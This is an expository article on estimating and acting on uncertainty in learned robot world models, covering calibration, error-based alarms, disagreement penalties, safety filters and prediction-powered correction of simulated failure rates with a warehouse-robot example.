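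They also tested C3 on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen under unfamiliar conditions. They recorded 50 trials, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, unfamiliar objects to handle, and items such as a towel attached to the gripper. C3 gave low confidence to faulty parts of the generated videos, such as areas where the model had shifted the colours towards those in its training data. Its calibration was only slightly worse than in familiar conditions.

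This suggests that C3 could warn the company about the new lamps before the robot starts work. The evidence is limited to a calibration plot and example videos, without rates of missed or false alarms. All five changes were also visible, and the items attached to the gripper did not noticeably alter how the robot moved. The smoother cardboard would give C3 the same images and actions as before, so its confidence would not change.

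C3 also did not track errors better than ordinary spread. The variance between repeated generations correlated with the error at 0.42, compared with −0.36 for C3's confidence (negative because higher confidence should mean a smaller error). C3's main advantage is that it needs only one generation.

Another method, S-QUBED, uses the spread itself. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, developed it for models that turn written prompts into videos. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of a prompt, and the video model generates ten videos from each. The method measures spread by entropy, h, which is larger when a distribution is more spread out. With ℓ for the original prompt, Z for the detailed one and V for the video, it calculates the total as

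h(V|ℓ) = h(V|Z) + h(Z|ℓ)

The last term measures how vague the original prompt is, and the method counts it as aleatoric. The term before it measures how much videos from the same detailed prompt differ, and counts as epistemic. (Strictly, the right-hand side is the entropy of the video and the detailed prompt together, which equals that of the video alone only if h(Z|V, ℓ) is zero.)

In tests on two collections of internet videos, generated videos tended to be less accurate when S-QUBED's total uncertainty was higher, though the evidence was weaker for one collection. The tests did not include robot actions or changed physics. Applying the method to a robot would also require interpreting its terms differently. If a bag sometimes spills and sometimes doesn't, even a perfect model will generate different videos from the same detailed prompt, and S-QUBED would count that variation as ignorance.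 S-QUBED's uncertainty estimate would stay the same with the smoother cardboard unless the prompt mentioned the change.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once the robot is at work, the company can compare each prediction with the next real image or sensor reading. In the same tests by Khan and Šiljak, this observed error rose by a factor of 2.08 on the slippery floor and 1.30 with the increased friction. When set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts, an alarm based on observed error detected 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, while one based on disagreement detected 6%.

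Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar difference with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. They trained its world model without the zone. When the car entered the zone, the disagreement between predictors hardly changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. But the observed error rose sharply on entry, early enough for a backup policy to steer the car away from the obstacle.

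Their method turns the observed errors into a margin for the next prediction. The margin is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum, and after each step

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. In the robot-arm tests, the target α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five misses. The system then judges safety by the worst state within the margin, so it becomes more cautious after a series of bad predictions.

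If the margin has no maximum, the share of misses over T steps is within 17/T of 20%, however the world changes. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds on Cao and Bansal's real robot, up to 37% of predictions could have missed. The limit applies to prediction errors, not accidents. They describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

On the real robot, which used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, disagreement helped in some cases. It rose when the arm jerked suddenly, because that action was unfamiliar. But when the model received old camera images, disagreement stayed low in the trial shown in detail, while the observed error stayed high. The physics had not changed in that test, so a large observed error isn't enough to tell what has gone wrong.

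New observations can also correct a model's predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, rollouts from unfamiliar states became more accurate when real images updated the latent state at each step.

Averaging prediction errors can hide an important one. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) reports an example with a model car. The system predicts the next 15 steps and starts retraining if the average error across all sensor readings, or the error in predicted reward, is unusually large. The average error surged when Domberg and Schildbach moved the policy from simulation to the real car. Later they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error barely changed. The error in the predicted rate of turn had risen sharply,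 and the other readings diluted it. For example, if one of 20 equal errors triples, the average rises by only 10%.

The company should therefore separately track the readings that matter most, such as how far a box slips in the gripper. Each extra alarm adds some false alarms, and the thresholds can become outdated. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only normal trials, and warns that hardware wear, sensor drift or a changed environment can make the expected error rates wrong.

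An alarm based on observations also can't go off until a mistake has actually happened. If a box starts to slip slowly, the robot may have time to put it down, but if it drops at once, the alarm can protect only later boxes. The alarm doesn't provide a new failure rate either. If the observed errors double after the cardboard changes, the company has good reason to stop relying on its 4% estimate, but the robot could now be failing 5% of the time or 50%.

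## Does acting on the spread make a policy safer?

Until now the company has used the spread to judge a finished policy. It could also use the spread to choose the robot's actions, by penalising those whose predicted outcomes vary widely or differ between its models. This makes the robot safer only if the actions with more spread are also more harmful.

Suppose a robot can carry a box along two routes. One crosses a heap of packing paper, and the models' predictions differ on how the paper will shift. This route has a simulated success rate of 0.96, a disagreement score of 0.5, and a 0.1% chance of hitting someone. The other route runs beside a walkway. It has a simulated success rate of 0.95, a disagreement score of only 0.1 because the arm's path is easy to predict, and a 2% chance of hitting someone. Without a penalty, the robot takes the route over the paper. If the planner subtracts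 0.1 times the disagreement score from the success rate, the routes score 0.91 and 0.94, and the robot takes the walkway route, where it is 20 times as likely to hit someone.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The best-known penalties come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings with no further trials. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy inside a learned model and replace the reward r with

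r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return if u is at least as large as the model's error wherever the simulated policy goes. Their proof starts from an exact formula for the gap between the simulated and real returns:

J_sim − J_real = Σ γ^(t+1) E[V(ŝ_{t+1}) − V(s_{t+1})]

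At each step t of a simulated rollout, ŝ_{t+1} is the model's next state, s_{t+1} is the next state that would really follow from the same state and action, and V is the real expected return from a state onward. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). The expected values of V(ŝ_{t+1}) and V(s_{t+1}) therefore differ by at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one. With λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), the penalty removes at least as much return as the model's errors could have added.

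The warehouse robot gets a single reward of 1 for success, so V lies between 0 and 1, and λ is 1 without discounting. If u is 0.0002 at each of 200 steps, the penalty totals 4 percentage points, and a simulated success rate of 96% implies a real rate of at least 92%. But if the model's actual error is 0.001 per step, the compounding-error bound allows a real rate as low as 76%, so the 92% guarantee no longer holds.

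If u is the disagreement between models, raising λ doesn't help when all five agree that a misplaced grasp will lift the box.

Yu and colleagues had no error estimate that met the condition, so they used the largest noise level that any model in the ensemble predicted. They say this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they treated λ as a setting to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents such penalties as a common approach, but describes u as ensemble disagreement.

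*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* tested the penalty on 12 sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots. On 11 of them, the average score was higher than with MBPO, the unpenalised method MOPO builds on. On the other, from a hopping robot, the penalised policy scored 23.7 and the unpenalised one 56.0, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The scores varied a lot between training runs, but a penalty evidently doesn't always help.

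### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any other pair sends the rollout to a state called HALT, where it stays and keeps receiving a large negative reward.

If the distribution of starting states is correct and rewards lie between −R and R, the return in this pessimistic model exceeds the real return by at most

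2γRα / (1 − γ)²

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this is 19.8, where returns can range from −100 to 100. The pessimistic return is therefore only an approximate lower bound, and it is loose unless α is tiny.

The practical version has no guaranteed α either. It trains four models and stops the rollout when any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In tests on four simulated robots, the pessimistic return never rose far above the real one during training. Without the HALT state, the policies for three of the robots often got worse after a few hundred updates, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the policies exploiting the model's errors.

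Yu and colleagues argue that subtracting a penalty has an advantage over stopping the rollout, because the policy can take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. Researchers still use both. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops rollouts much as MOReL does, but gives zero reward afterwards where MOReL gives a negative one. Zero reward deters a policy only if it could expect to earn more by continuing. A robot that loses a point every second might gain by heading for the unfamiliar region, because its losses would end there.

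The scores in all these tests are average returns. They show that caution can stop a policy from exploiting a model, but not how often the robots had accidents.

### Penalising randomness

The maze with three bridges, which Vlastelica and colleagues built, gives a more direct test of safety, because the agent fails if it falls into the lava. Their planner's penalty for aleatoric uncertainty has the form

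cost = w Σ √(average variance the networks predict at each step)

The baseline was the PETS planner, which judges a plan by its average cost over sampled rollouts. PETS and the planner that penalizes spread used the same learned model, trained on data from the whole maze. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and succeeded in only 58% of runs. With the penalty, success rose to as much as 96%, but when the penalty's weight w was too large, the agent became so cautious that it barely moved.

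The PETS planner accounts for a danger only if one of its sampled rollouts ends badly. The penalty uses the predicted variance directly, so it can count against a plan even when no sampled rollout ends in the lava. The penalty works well in this maze because the same wind makes the agent's position unpredictable and blows it into the lava.

In another test, a robot arm's grip was unreliable over part of a table. With the penalty, the arm slid the box across that part and lifted it only where the grip was reliable, so it dropped the box in fewer than 20% of trials even with considerable noise. However, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, as it did in one of the other three tasks. Those results show that it helps to know where the world is random, but a learned model may get that wrong.

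### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a failure that the robot can no longer avoid. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe that runs inside a latent world model. It assigns every predicted state a safety margin:

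margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

A classifier trained on recorded failures outputs ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z looks like a failure. The second term is negative if the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The filter estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If that estimate is too low, a backup policy takes over.

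The threshold, set from held-out recordings, limits how often the filter flags familiar trajectories as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of dangerous ones.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 starting positions.

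| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Recorded failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Disagreement only, no failures in the training data | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| UNISafe, which uses both | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Both, with a simpler measure of disagreement | 18% | 28% | 54% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, and using both kinds of information worked better than either alone. It also intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that used only recorded failures.

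UNISafe measures disagreement as the total spread of the ensemble's predictions minus the average spread within each member's prediction. The simpler measure in the last row is the variance of the members' mean predictions. It gave the lowest failure rate in the table, but the robot completed the task less often than with no filter. A low failure rate can therefore come partly from the robot not finishing the task.

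A test with a simulated car helps explain why disagreement worked. The model was trained on 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the forbidden area, yet a filter based on disagreement alone separated safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 94%. The people or programs that collect such data avoid danger on purpose, so unfamiliar states are often dangerous.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored disagreement. They warn that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that UNISafe assumes there are no unknown disturbances. The company's smoother cardboard would be such a disturbance.

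### A penalty on a real walking robot

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies entirely inside RWM-U, the five-predictor model that Singh later examined. They then ran the policies on a real four-legged robot and a humanoid. Their penalty on disagreement among the predictors has the same form as MOPO's.

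For the four-legged robot, the best policy had a normalised score of 0.91, using a world model trained on 800,000 simulated steps and 200,000 real ones. The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained in a carefully tuned simulator, without a world model, scored 0.88. With 600,000 real steps and 400,000 simulated ones, the score dropped to 0.59. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few of the risky movements from which a model learns what a fall looks like.

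The robot's behaviour depended heavily on the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but the real robot walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With λ = 2, it stood still or made small, useless movements. The good results came from λ = 1. The smallest penalty would have looked best judged by rewards inside the model, so the company would need trials outside the model to choose λ.

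Singh found that this model's disagreement was far too small but ranked errors well. The ranking may be enough for training, since a larger λ can partly make up for a spread that is too small. But the penalised return is then no longer a lower bound on the real return, so the company couldn't report it as a cautious estimate of performance.

### Better driving, harder crashes

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses disagreement among five small networks to discard whole rollouts. The networks predict the next observation in compressed form, and the variance of their predictions is the uncertainty. A state counts as risky if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of the rollout. If at least a quarter of a rollout's states are risky, the policy doesn't learn from that rollout.

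Comparing each state with others at the same step allows for the normal growth of uncertainty during a rollout. But it also makes the threshold relative, so if all the rollouts became equally unreliable, the average would rise with them and the filter would discard few or none.

In a simulated highway task, the method drove further than DreamerV3, which it builds on, but was not clearly safer. It earned a reward of 476 and drove 502 metres per trial, compared with 375 and 391 metres for DreamerV3. Its average crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. The longer distance may explain this, since the ratio of crash intensity to distance is about 6 for both.

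Besides using disagreement to filter rollouts, the method gave a bonus for it during exploration, as the maze planner does for epistemic uncertainty. Each part improved the driving reward on its own, and the two together improved it most. If the researchers had measured only reward and distance, they might have mistaken the result for an improvement in safety.

### A robot that moved closer to obstacles

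The clearest evidence against using disagreement as a measure of risk comes from *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026). In it, a simulated robot has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar uses 32 laser beams to measure how far away things are, but not how they are moving. Touching an obstacle ends the trial.

At every step, the planner uses the world model to simulate 50 possible action sequences, each ten steps long, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Apart from a small charge for large movements, the cost is

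cost = final distance to the goal + λ × risk

Wang kept the model and planner the same and tried four measures of risk. One was disagreement between models. Another was the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The other two used lidar to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle along the planned path and the time until the robot would come too close to one. The table gives the share of 200 trials that ended in a collision. A λ of 0 means no penalty.

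| Measure of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time until too close | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The more the planner avoided disagreement between its models, the more often the robot crashed. To find out why, Wang compared disagreement with how close the robot actually was to obstacles in about 50,000 states. The correlation was only 0.108 overall, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles, 0.04 in open space and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Once the lidar has picked up an obstacle, the models can predict what the robot will sense next, so they agree. They disagree more in open areas for which they have little data. A planner that avoids disagreement therefore steers the robot away from open space and into narrow gaps, where its predictions are more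 certain.

Better predictions didn't make the robot safer either. In a separate comparison of four world models without a risk penalty, the most accurate had half the squared error of the least accurate, but their collision rates were similar, at 12% and 14% of trials. The ensemble was more accurate than two of the single models, yet the robot collided in 38% of trials when using it.

The evidence that the penalty increased collisions is weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce them. With 200 trials each, the 95% intervals for 26% and 34% overlap (about 20–33% and 28–41%). Wang tested all the measures on the same scenes, which allows a more sensitive paired test, but reports that test only for disagreement against the collision predictor at λ = 5. That difference, 34% against 14%, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 26% baseline is also puzzling because it doesn't match the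 collision rate of any of the four world models (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%).

The ensemble had only three members, so its disagreement is very noisy. For normally distributed predictions, a standard deviation computed from three values varies by about half its average. More members would reduce this noise but probably wouldn't change the main result, because a larger ensemble's predictions should also agree for obstacles that are easy to predict.

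The lidar measures also had an advantage, because a collision in this arena means being too close to an obstacle, and the planner computed the distances from the obstacles' current positions. Few tasks allow the danger to be measured so directly. A warehouse robot, for example, has no sensor that measures how close a box is to slipping, so the collision predictor is the more relevant comparison. It has to be trained on recorded accidents, and during planning it is applied to states predicted by the world model, so the model's errors affect its output.

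Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot can't observe everything that matters and a small difference in movement can cause an accident. Wang says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in smoother, fully observable tasks. The study did not test camera images. Wang recommends first checking any proposed risk measure against recorded outcomes, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUROC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed this check, with an AUROC of 0.60.

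### Risk differences that didn't exist

A planner needs to know which of the available actions is safer, not how dangerous the situation is overall. Prasad tested whether spread can identify the safer action in distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a distribution of returns for every action. These agents have no world model, and Prasad does not claim that the results carry over to world models without further tests. The audit examines a similar use of spread in a setting where the true answer can be measured.

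The audit looks for states where the agent's distributions imply a trade-off between its two best actions. It averages the absolute difference between their returns at matching quantiles, then subtracts the absolute difference between their means. Suppose one action always returns 1 and the other returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The quantiles differ by 1 on average and the means are equal, so the result is 1. If one action always returns 3 and the other always returns 1, the result is 0 because the first is better at every quantile.

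Prasad saved the game at each of these states, restarted it 2,000 times per action, and compared the returns with the agent's prediction. The audit covered 33 agents, trained with three algorithms on simplified versions of three Atari games. In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the audit refuted 40% to 95% of those trade-offs, depending on the algorithm and game, and confirmed almost none. In some states of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, but the agent still predicted a wide range of returns.

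To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad ran it on the corridor task described earlier, in which some steps offer a gamble of known size. The audit confirmed 96–100% of the planted risk differences, and the agents nearly always identified the safer action. So the methods can learn risk correctly in a short task where the stakes are visible.

In the games, acting on the predicted risk sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The audit measured how often each rule picked the better action in states where one action really had a better CVaR at the 10% level. The figures below are for one of the algorithms.

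| Game | States | Action with the better predicted CVaR | Action with the higher predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

In Seaquest, the agent would have done better by ignoring its risk estimates. The number of states is small, but Prasad found nothing in the agents' outputs that would have predicted which games had useful estimates.

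Averaging five agents reduced the number of false trade-offs, but the remaining ones were still unreliable. Rescaling the predictions lowered the refutation rate only because it shrank them until they implied no real trade-off. A distribution can therefore pass a calibration check and still be useless for choosing between actions.

### When the penalty helps

The favourable results come from tasks where the cause of the spread was also a cause of harm. In the maze, that cause was the wind. In the block and car tests, disagreement marked situations that were rare or absent in the recordings because they were dangerous. In Wang's arena, by contrast, the dangerous objects were the predictable ones.

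Penalties are also most useful against a policy that exploits the model's errors, because penalising disagreement can discourage this even if disagreement predicts accidents poorly. MOPO, MOReL and RWM-U addressed this problem. A planner that compares 50 short action sequences has much less opportunity to exploit errors, so the penalty helps it less.

Whether acting on the spread makes a policy safer also depends on whether caution is safe. A walking robot that stands still doesn't fall, and an arm that stops doesn't knock over the tower. But a robot that stops in front of a moving obstacle can still be hit, and a warehouse robot that hesitates while holding a heavy box may be more likely to drop it.

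The company could test its own penalty by giving the robot two plans in the same starting scene and trying both several times, with no people nearby. The comparison has to be within scenes, as these invented figures show:

| Box | Plan | Disagreement | Boxes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A | 1 | 2% |
| Light | B | 2 | 1% |
| Heavy | A | 5 | 12% |
| Heavy | B | 6 | 10% |

Over all four rows, the rank correlation between disagreement and dropped boxes is 0.6, but this doesn't support a penalty on disagreement, because the robot can choose only the plan, not whether the next box is heavy. If the plans are otherwise equal, the penalty makes it choose plan A whether or not the box is heavy, and plan A drops more boxes.

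If disagreement failed this test, the company could still use it during training to keep a policy from exploiting the model. To choose between plans, the company would do better to train a predictor on recorded drops, including drops of heavy boxes.

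## What can be guaranteed, and how do real trials correct the estimate?

Suppose the company trains a new policy that also puts boxes on the top shelf, which the old policy never used. Two different warehouses could have produced exactly the same recordings, so the company can't tell from them which one it owns. In one, the top shelf is firm and 2% of the boxes placed there fall, while in the other, the shelf tips when touched and half of them fall.

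Training on these recordings gives the same world model in both warehouses, apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with the shelf. As with the smoother cardboard, the rollouts therefore have the same distribution in both, and so does anything the evaluator computes from them. Let T be any estimate of the failure rate, and p₁ and p₂ the real rates. Since T has the same distribution in both cases,

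E|T − p₁| + E|T − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The right-hand side is 48 percentage points, so in at least one warehouse the estimate is off by at least 24 points on average, no matter how many rollouts we run.

The model might still predict this shelf's behavior correctly if it also learned from recordings of many other warehouses. But the company would then be assuming that its shelf resembles the ones in those warehouses, and it can't check that assumption with rollouts.

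*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) uses a small example of this kind to prove a limit on evaluation from recordings. An agent moves at random to one of two states and then turns left or right. If the first trial reaches the first state (a 50% chance), the data-collection rule makes the agent turn left in every later trial. In one possible world nothing earns a reward, and in the other a right turn earns 1. The policy under evaluation always turns right, so its return is 0 or 1 depending on the world, and recordings of left turns are not enough to determine which, however many there are.

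A policy can also be good without anyone being able to prove it. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a row of slot machines, where the recordings contain many plays of the best machine and none of the others. A cautious learner will choose the best machine, but to guarantee that its choice is within ε of the best, it has to play every other machine on the order of 1/ε² times. The company has an easier question because it only needs to know how often its own policy fails, and it can find out by running that policy.

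When an agent that plans with a world model does badly, the cause may be the model or the agent's way of choosing actions. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that recordings of the agent's own trials can't always show which is at fault, no matter how many recordings there are, because the difference may lie entirely in actions the agent never tried.

If the recordings contain a few examples of an action, training can give those examples more weight, but if they contain none, someone has to perform the action (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*). The paper's method counts the missing examples of each action. With 1,000 recordings, ten possible actions and a maximum weight of 20, an action needs at least 1,000/(10 × 20) = 5 recordings.

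A guarantee for the new policy therefore requires either an assumption about what the recordings leave out or some real trials.

### Assuming that the truth is among the plausible models

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory gives a probability for the recorded data and a probability that an action will cause harm. A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it seemed before the data) times the probability it gives to the data. Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory gives, because averaging over the theories can hide a danger if the others outweigh the correct one.

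To decide which theories are plausible enough, they rank them from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over listed theories i of P(harm | theory i)

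The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average. The inverse therefore has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If it doesn't, the posterior stays above δ times the prior, which is more than α, so the true theory stays on the list. This version doesn't require independent data. A version for independent data uses a single cautious theory, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

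For the top shelf, suppose the company gives the "firm" and "tipping" theories a prior of 50% each. The recordings leave these odds unchanged. The average failure rate is 26%, but the bound is 50%, so the company would not deploy the policy yet. If the robot then places six boxes on the shelf and none falls, the posterior of the tipping theory drops to about 1.7%. With δ = 5% and α = 0.024, that is low enough to remove the theory from the list, and the bound falls to 2%.

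Six trials are enough only because the company assumed that no other theory was possible. Without that assumption, six trials with no failures rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the original list with a prior above zero, and a handful of trained networks almost certainly doesn't include it. The company could use the highest failure rate predicted by its five models, 14%, instead of the average, 4%, but the real rate could still be higher.

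A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it also makes the bound more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this tradeoff in a simulated game with ten slot machines and 1,024 equally likely theories about what they pay. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. A 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the safeguard performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

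The risk limit for each action also has to account for the length of the task. Even a safeguard using the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a 93% risk in total.

Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, along with computing the posteriors and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough. Like the pessimistic penalties that planners subtract from the reward, the bound protects only against the errors it allows for.

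### Correcting the average with paired trials

Prediction-powered inference uses real trials to correct a simulated failure rate, without assuming anything about how good the world model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many predictions that are easy to produce. It builds on an older estimator from survey sampling.

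In a paired trial, the real robot and the world model start from the same scene. Let Y be 1 if the real robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let f be the simulated result on the same scale. With N rollouts and n paired trials,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated results. Any bias in the model is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, so it cancels on average. Bias in the judge also cancels, provided the judge scores all the rollouts in the same way and the real outcomes are correct.

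Suppose the warehouse company has its 1,000 rollouts, with a failure rate of 4%, and runs 50 paired trials:

| | Model predicts failure | Model predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails | 2 | 3 |
| Robot succeeds | 0 | 45 |

The robot failed five times. The model predicted two of those failures and gave no false alarms. The average difference is 3/50, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 4% + 6% = 10%.

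The 95% margin of error depends on the variance of the differences and the variance of the simulated results:

1.96 × √(σ²_{Y−f}/n + σ²_f/N) = 1.96 × √(0.0564/50 + 0.0384/1,000)

This comes to about 6.7 percentage points. The real trials alone would also give 10%, but with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.09/50), or 8.3 points. Without the rollouts, the company would need about 77 real trials, 27 more than it ran, to reach a margin of 6.7 points. The rollouts alone would have given 4% plus or minus 1.2 points, which is precise but far too low.

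In this example, the rollouts narrow the margin but don't change the estimate, because the model predicted a 4% failure rate both in the 50 paired scenes and overall. If it had predicted 6% overall, the paired scenes would have been easier than usual, and the corrected estimate would have been 12%.

Even an unlimited number of rollouts would reduce the margin only from 6.7 to 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences. To reach a margin of one point, the company would need about 2,170 paired trials and many rollouts, or about 3,460 real trials with no rollouts.

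### Tests on a real robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied this method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They had about 120 real objects and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. They used up to 2,100 other objects for the additional simulated trials. They ran the simulations in a conventional physics simulator and name video world models as a possible next step.

The experiments covered two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations and was tested on how well it generalized to other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy with extra training on seven objects. The scores gave partial credit, for example for a successful grasp. Each estimate used 60 paired results and aimed for 90% confidence.

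For the tomato policy, the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was about 0.7. The rollouts narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. For π0, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the rollouts reduced the number of trials needed by just over 20%.

Leaving out the hardest starting position removed the benefit. The average real score of π0 was then 0.98, the correlation was −0.05, and none of the team's methods did better than the real trials alone. The remaining real scores varied little, and the simulator didn't predict that variation. This is discouraging for the warehouse company, whose robot also succeeds most of the time.

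Single trials are hard to match because the outcome depends partly on chance, so Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed. For each real starting position, they also ran 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions and averaged the scores. The company could similarly run 20 rollouts from each scene and set f to the share that fail. The spread of rollouts from one scene would then serve as a prediction for that scene, and the paired trials would correct its errors.

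### When a poor model makes the estimate worse

Suppose the robot still failed in five of the same 50 real trials and the model again predicted two failures, but for boxes that the robot handled successfully. The simulated rate in the paired scenes is still 4% and the corrected estimate is still 10%. But five differences are now +1 and two are −1, so their variance rises from 0.0564 to 0.1364. The margin becomes 10.3 points, which is wider than the 8.3 points from the real trials alone.

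A model can therefore predict a policy's average well and still be of little use for the correction. To be useful, it must predict failure in the scenes where the robot really fails. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. In the original warehouse example, the correlation is 0.61 and its square is about 0.37, so 50 paired trials are as informative as about 80 real trials alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be only 4%.

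A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the contribution of the simulated results by a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_paired)

Here Ȳ is the real failure rate, and f̄_all and f̄_paired are the simulated failure rates over all rollouts and over the paired scenes. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the simulated rates from the estimate. The method estimates the best λ from the paired trials, so λ should be close to 0 when the model is useless.

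With few trials, however, the error in λ can outweigh the benefit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed results, this method does better than the real trials alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.14 for 50 paired trials and 0.24 for 20. The usual formula always produces a narrower interval than the real trials alone, even when the actual error is larger. In one test with 20 labelled cases of protein data, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. Choosing λ with one half of the trials and computing the estimate with the other, then swapping the halves, removes the bias, but the correlation then has to be higher for the method to help.

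### Why the margin is only approximate

The 6.7-point margin assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when 47 of the 50 differences are zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in tests of language models, normal intervals often fail with small samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remain reliable. For a failure count, *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a two-sided version of the binomial bound that Vincent and colleagues apply to rollouts. For five failures in 50 real trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%, while the normal interval runs from 1.7% to 18.3%. The normal interval's upper end, which matters more for safety, is too low.

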